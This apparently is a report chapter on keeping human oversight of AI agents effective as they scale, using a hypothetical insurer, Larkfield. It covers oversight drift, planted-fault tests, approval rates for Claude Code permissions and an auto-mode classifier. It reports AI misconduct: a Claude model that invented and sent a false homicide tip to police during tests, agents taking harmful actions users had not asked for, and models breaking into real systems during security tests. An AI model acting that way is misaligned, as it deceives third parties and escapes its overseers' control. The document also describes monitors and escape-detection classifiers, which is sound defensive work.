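Giving the auditor full credit would cut the requirement from 25 overseers to two, so a company has a strong motive to overstate its auditor's accuracy. If the 90% figure comes from a test on 100 known faults, the true rate could be as low as 82%, and the auditor would then clear seven faulty actions a week instead of four. A cautious rule would use the lower figure and require the auditor to run on a different model from the agents, because *Law at the Speed of AI* cites evidence that language models recognise their own outputs and rate them more highly.

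The share of cleared actions that people should check depends on how much harm a fault can do. Checking half of them takes 188 hours a week and finds two faulty actions. If an hour of review costs $60, each fault costs about $5,650 to find, or $14,500 if overseers notice only 39% of the faults they look at. Larkfield could keep full human review for actions where a fault might do more harm than it costs to find, and rely more on the auditor for the rest.

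## Noticing drift and acting on it

At Larkfield's rate of growth, a staffing rule that was right in January can be badly out of date by summer. The company's record of faults may not show this, because overseers who check less carefully record fewer faults.

Suppose that in the second January, Larkfield's 13 overseers spend 6 minutes on each check and notice 60% of the faults in the actions they check. A manager then asks them to cover more actions, so they cut each check to 3 minutes and notice only 20%.

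| Each week | 6 minutes per check | 3 minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked, chosen at random | 2,600 | 5,200 |
| Coverage | 6.5% | 13% |
| Faulty actions among those checked | 26 | 52 |
| Faulty actions recorded | 16 | 10 |
| Recorded fault rate | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The overseers now stop fewer faulty actions, and the agents' true fault rate is still 1%. The manager's figures look better, though, because coverage has doubled and the recorded fault rate has fallen by two-thirds.

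### Oversight saturation

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for this weakening of review when agents act faster than people can follow. The report offers six main controls.

| Control | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Capacity thresholds | Sets the most reviews one person may do in a period, for each level of risk |
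| Triage by risk | Lets automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sends people the rest |
| Analysis tools | Gives overseers software that searches, groups and summarises agents' logs |
| Authority to intervene | Lets overseers pause work, withdraw an agent's access and undo its actions |
| Tests of oversight | Plants known faults among real actions and counts how many people catch |
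| Decisions kept for people | Reserves some work for people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills |

The capacity threshold is the most useful of these against drift because, when the load exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The report leaves each organisation to set its own threshold.

### Signs of drift

Several signs can reveal drift before a serious failure does. They probably tend to appear in the order below, although no study seems to have tracked them all in one organisation.

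Unregistered agents are usually the first sign of drift, because people can build an agent before any overseer hears about it. Larkfield can repeat its comparison of two lists every quarter and track the share of agents missing from its register. It should also record when each agent was created, to tell new agents from old ones it has only just found.

Next, actions start to wait longer for review. The company can track the average wait and the age of the oldest waiting action, separately for each level of risk, because a short average can hide a payment that has waited a week. A storm that brings an insurer thousands of extra claims could also cause a long queue, but that queue should shrink once the claims stop, while drift makes a queue keep growing.

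A queue may also shrink because overseers have begun to rush. The review system logs how long each action was open before the overseer decided. The median time is a better measure than the average, because an action left open over lunch adds an hour to the total. Reviews can also become faster for good reasons, such as a better tool or simpler cases. To check whether overseers are rushing, Larkfield can time them on a fixed set of past actions and see whether they still find the same faults.

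Approval rates near 100% are hard to interpret. If 1% of actions are faulty, overseers who caught every fault in a random sample would approve 99%, and overseers who caught only a fifth of the faults would approve 99.8%. The rate is more informative for actions that an AI auditor has flagged. About 15% of Larkfield's flagged actions are faulty, so careful overseers would approve about 85% of them. Overseers who approved 98% would be catching at most 13% of the faults.

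Overseers may then raise fewer objections of any kind, whether by rejecting actions, questioning a deployer, referring a case to a manager or suspending an agent. Counting objections for each overseer is better than using a team total, because one conscientious person may be raising most of them. Objections can also fall because deployers have fixed the faults that overseers used to object to. In that case, overseers should still object to faults that the company plants to test them.

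Finally, customers, regulators or other companies begin to find faults that the overseers missed. Larkfield can record who first reported each confirmed fault. If overseers found 16 in a week and customers found four more, outsiders would have found 20% of the total. An easier complaints form could raise that share even if the quality of review stayed the same. Outsiders' reports are also a late sign, because they come after the harm has happened.

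### How often users approve agents' requests

Coding agents provide some of the best data on approval rates, because many of them ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so even careful users would have approved most of them.

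Users were more willing to object to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented. This suggests that people still read requests that are infrequent and seem important.

Many users had also switched off some of the requests. In June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that automatically approved certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. An approval rate counts only the requests that people still see, so it misses this kind of drift.

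Anthropic also tested how well people spot a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands that it let through, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 943. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but low stakes alone don't easily explain why they did worse as the session went on. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells the product.

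In response, Anthropic changed the default. In March it had introduced an optional "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in this mode unless users had already chosen another. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

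Data from real use also favoured auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison was not randomised, so people may have used the two modes for different work.

In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The classifier judges whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, so an agent could pass every check and still write a program that gives the wrong answer.

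### Planted faults

Airports also plant faults, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. The airport can then estimate how often screeners detect such images, and the screeners get feedback they rarely get from real bags.

Planted images may also help screeners stay alert by making threats less rare. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for objects in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test with many planted faults may therefore overestimate how well people catch faults in ordinary work.

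Larkfield could add 20 planted faults a week to the 2,600 actions its overseers check. The share of faulty actions would rise only from 1% to about 1.8%, and the extra checks would take two hours. If the overseers found 12 of the 20, their estimated detection rate would be 60%. The margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share found and *n* is the number planted. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the margin is about 21 percentage points, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81%.

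One such result is weak evidence that review has become worse, because overseers who normally find 75% of faults would still find 12 or fewer out of 20 about one time in ten. After five weeks, Larkfield would have planted 100 faults, and the margin of error would fall to about 10 points. Each of the 13 overseers would have seen only about eight of them, too few to compare one overseer with another.

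The detection rate also helps correct the company's records:

estimated faults among checked actions = faults recorded ÷ detection rate

In the first table, dividing 16 by 0.6 gives about 27 faults in 2,600 actions, and dividing 10 by 0.2 gives 50 in 5,200. Both rates are about 1%, so the apparent improvement disappears. But these estimates are only as precise as the percentages behind them. If the 60% comes from just 20 planted faults, the true number of faults in the first case could be anywhere from about 20 to 40.

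Planted faults can also help the company choose a remedy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests comparing what overseers catch under their normal workload with what people find when they have enough time. If Larkfield's overseers find 60% of faults on a normal day but 90% without time pressure, they need fewer actions to check. If they find 60% either way, they probably need training or better information.

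### A false tip to Philadelphia police

Even an AI developer can take months to notice what its own agents have done. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

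The model wrote in its tip that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. A reviewer who only checked the action against a list of prohibited ones might therefore have approved it.

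Anthropic apparently found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. These dates come from a police statement summarised in The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site. The police had not noticed the tip before then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, but they still called the delay "unacceptable".

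Fortune doesn't report how many people were checking these tests or how many runs each had to cover, so it isn't clear whether a shortage of overseers contributed to the delay. The delay could also have come from monitoring software that wasn't set up to detect this kind of action.

In another case at Anthropic, a search missed an incident because it left out some of the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases where a model had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents. In August, while preparing records for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, staff came across a set of transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

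Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further incidents as serious as the four. People would have needed about 575 working years to read those transcripts at 6 minutes each. Hiring a few more reviewers would therefore have made little difference, but a complete list of which tests had internet access might have revealed the January incident sooner.

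### Responses, from fastest to slowest

Deployers are likely to object to any new restriction, so it helps to agree in advance on what will trigger one. Larkfield could, for example, pause new deployments whenever reviews take up more than 80% of the overseers' time for two weeks in a row. The times below are rough estimates for a company of its size.

| Response | Time before it helps | Main cost |
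|---|---|---|
| Pause new deployments | The same day | Teams wait for useful agents, and some may build them in secret |
| Narrow permissions | Days | Employees have to complete some steps themselves |
| Retire idle agents | Weeks | An agent that runs once a year may be missing when someone needs it |
| Standardise designs | Months | Deployers rebuild agents and lose some custom features |
| Add automated screening | Months, including testing | Computing, and time to review what the system flags |
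| Train more overseers | Three months or longer | Pay, and time from experienced overseers |

Without a pause, the number of actions at Larkfield would grow 41% in three months. A pause prevents much of that growth, but it doesn't reduce the existing load, and agents already in use may still take on more work.

Narrower permissions can reduce the number of actions overseers must review. Suppose Larkfield's agents could prepare certain payments but not send them, and this cut high-risk actions from 4,000 a week to 2,000. Reviewing the remaining actions would take 200 hours, just within the 208 that 13 overseers have at 80% utilisation. If employees took two minutes to check and send each of the other 2,000 payments, they would spend 67 hours a week on them, or about seven minutes per deployer. Anthropic imposed a broader restriction after the false tip, turning off live internet access for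 all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

Retiring idle agents reduces audit work but doesn't shorten the queue of actions, because idle agents don't take any. If 600 of Larkfield's 2,000 agents were idle, removing them would save 1,950 hours of audits a year, or about 38 hours a week. The company could keep their settings for a year in case someone needs an agent again.

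Standard templates let one audit cover many agents, although someone still has to check each copy's permissions. Suppose Larkfield rebuilt 1,000 agents from 20 templates and each permissions check took half an hour. Auditing those agents would take 565 hours a year instead of 3,250. But a fault in one template could affect every agent built from it.

A company can install automated screening quickly, but measuring how many faults it misses takes time. Anthropic took almost five months to move auto mode from an option to the default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built for its internal tests to detect attempts to escape the test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so the action doesn't go ahead while the alert waits in a queue.

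Training takes longest, so it should start on the same day as the pause. Larkfield needs 12 more overseers to check all its high-risk actions. At $60 an hour and 20 hours a week each, they would cost about $750,000 a year. If each trainee needed two hours a week of an experienced overseer's time, review capacity would fall by 9% during training. But if the pause and narrower permissions kept the number of high-risk actions from growing, the company would need no more than 25 overseers when the trainees were ready, instead of 36.
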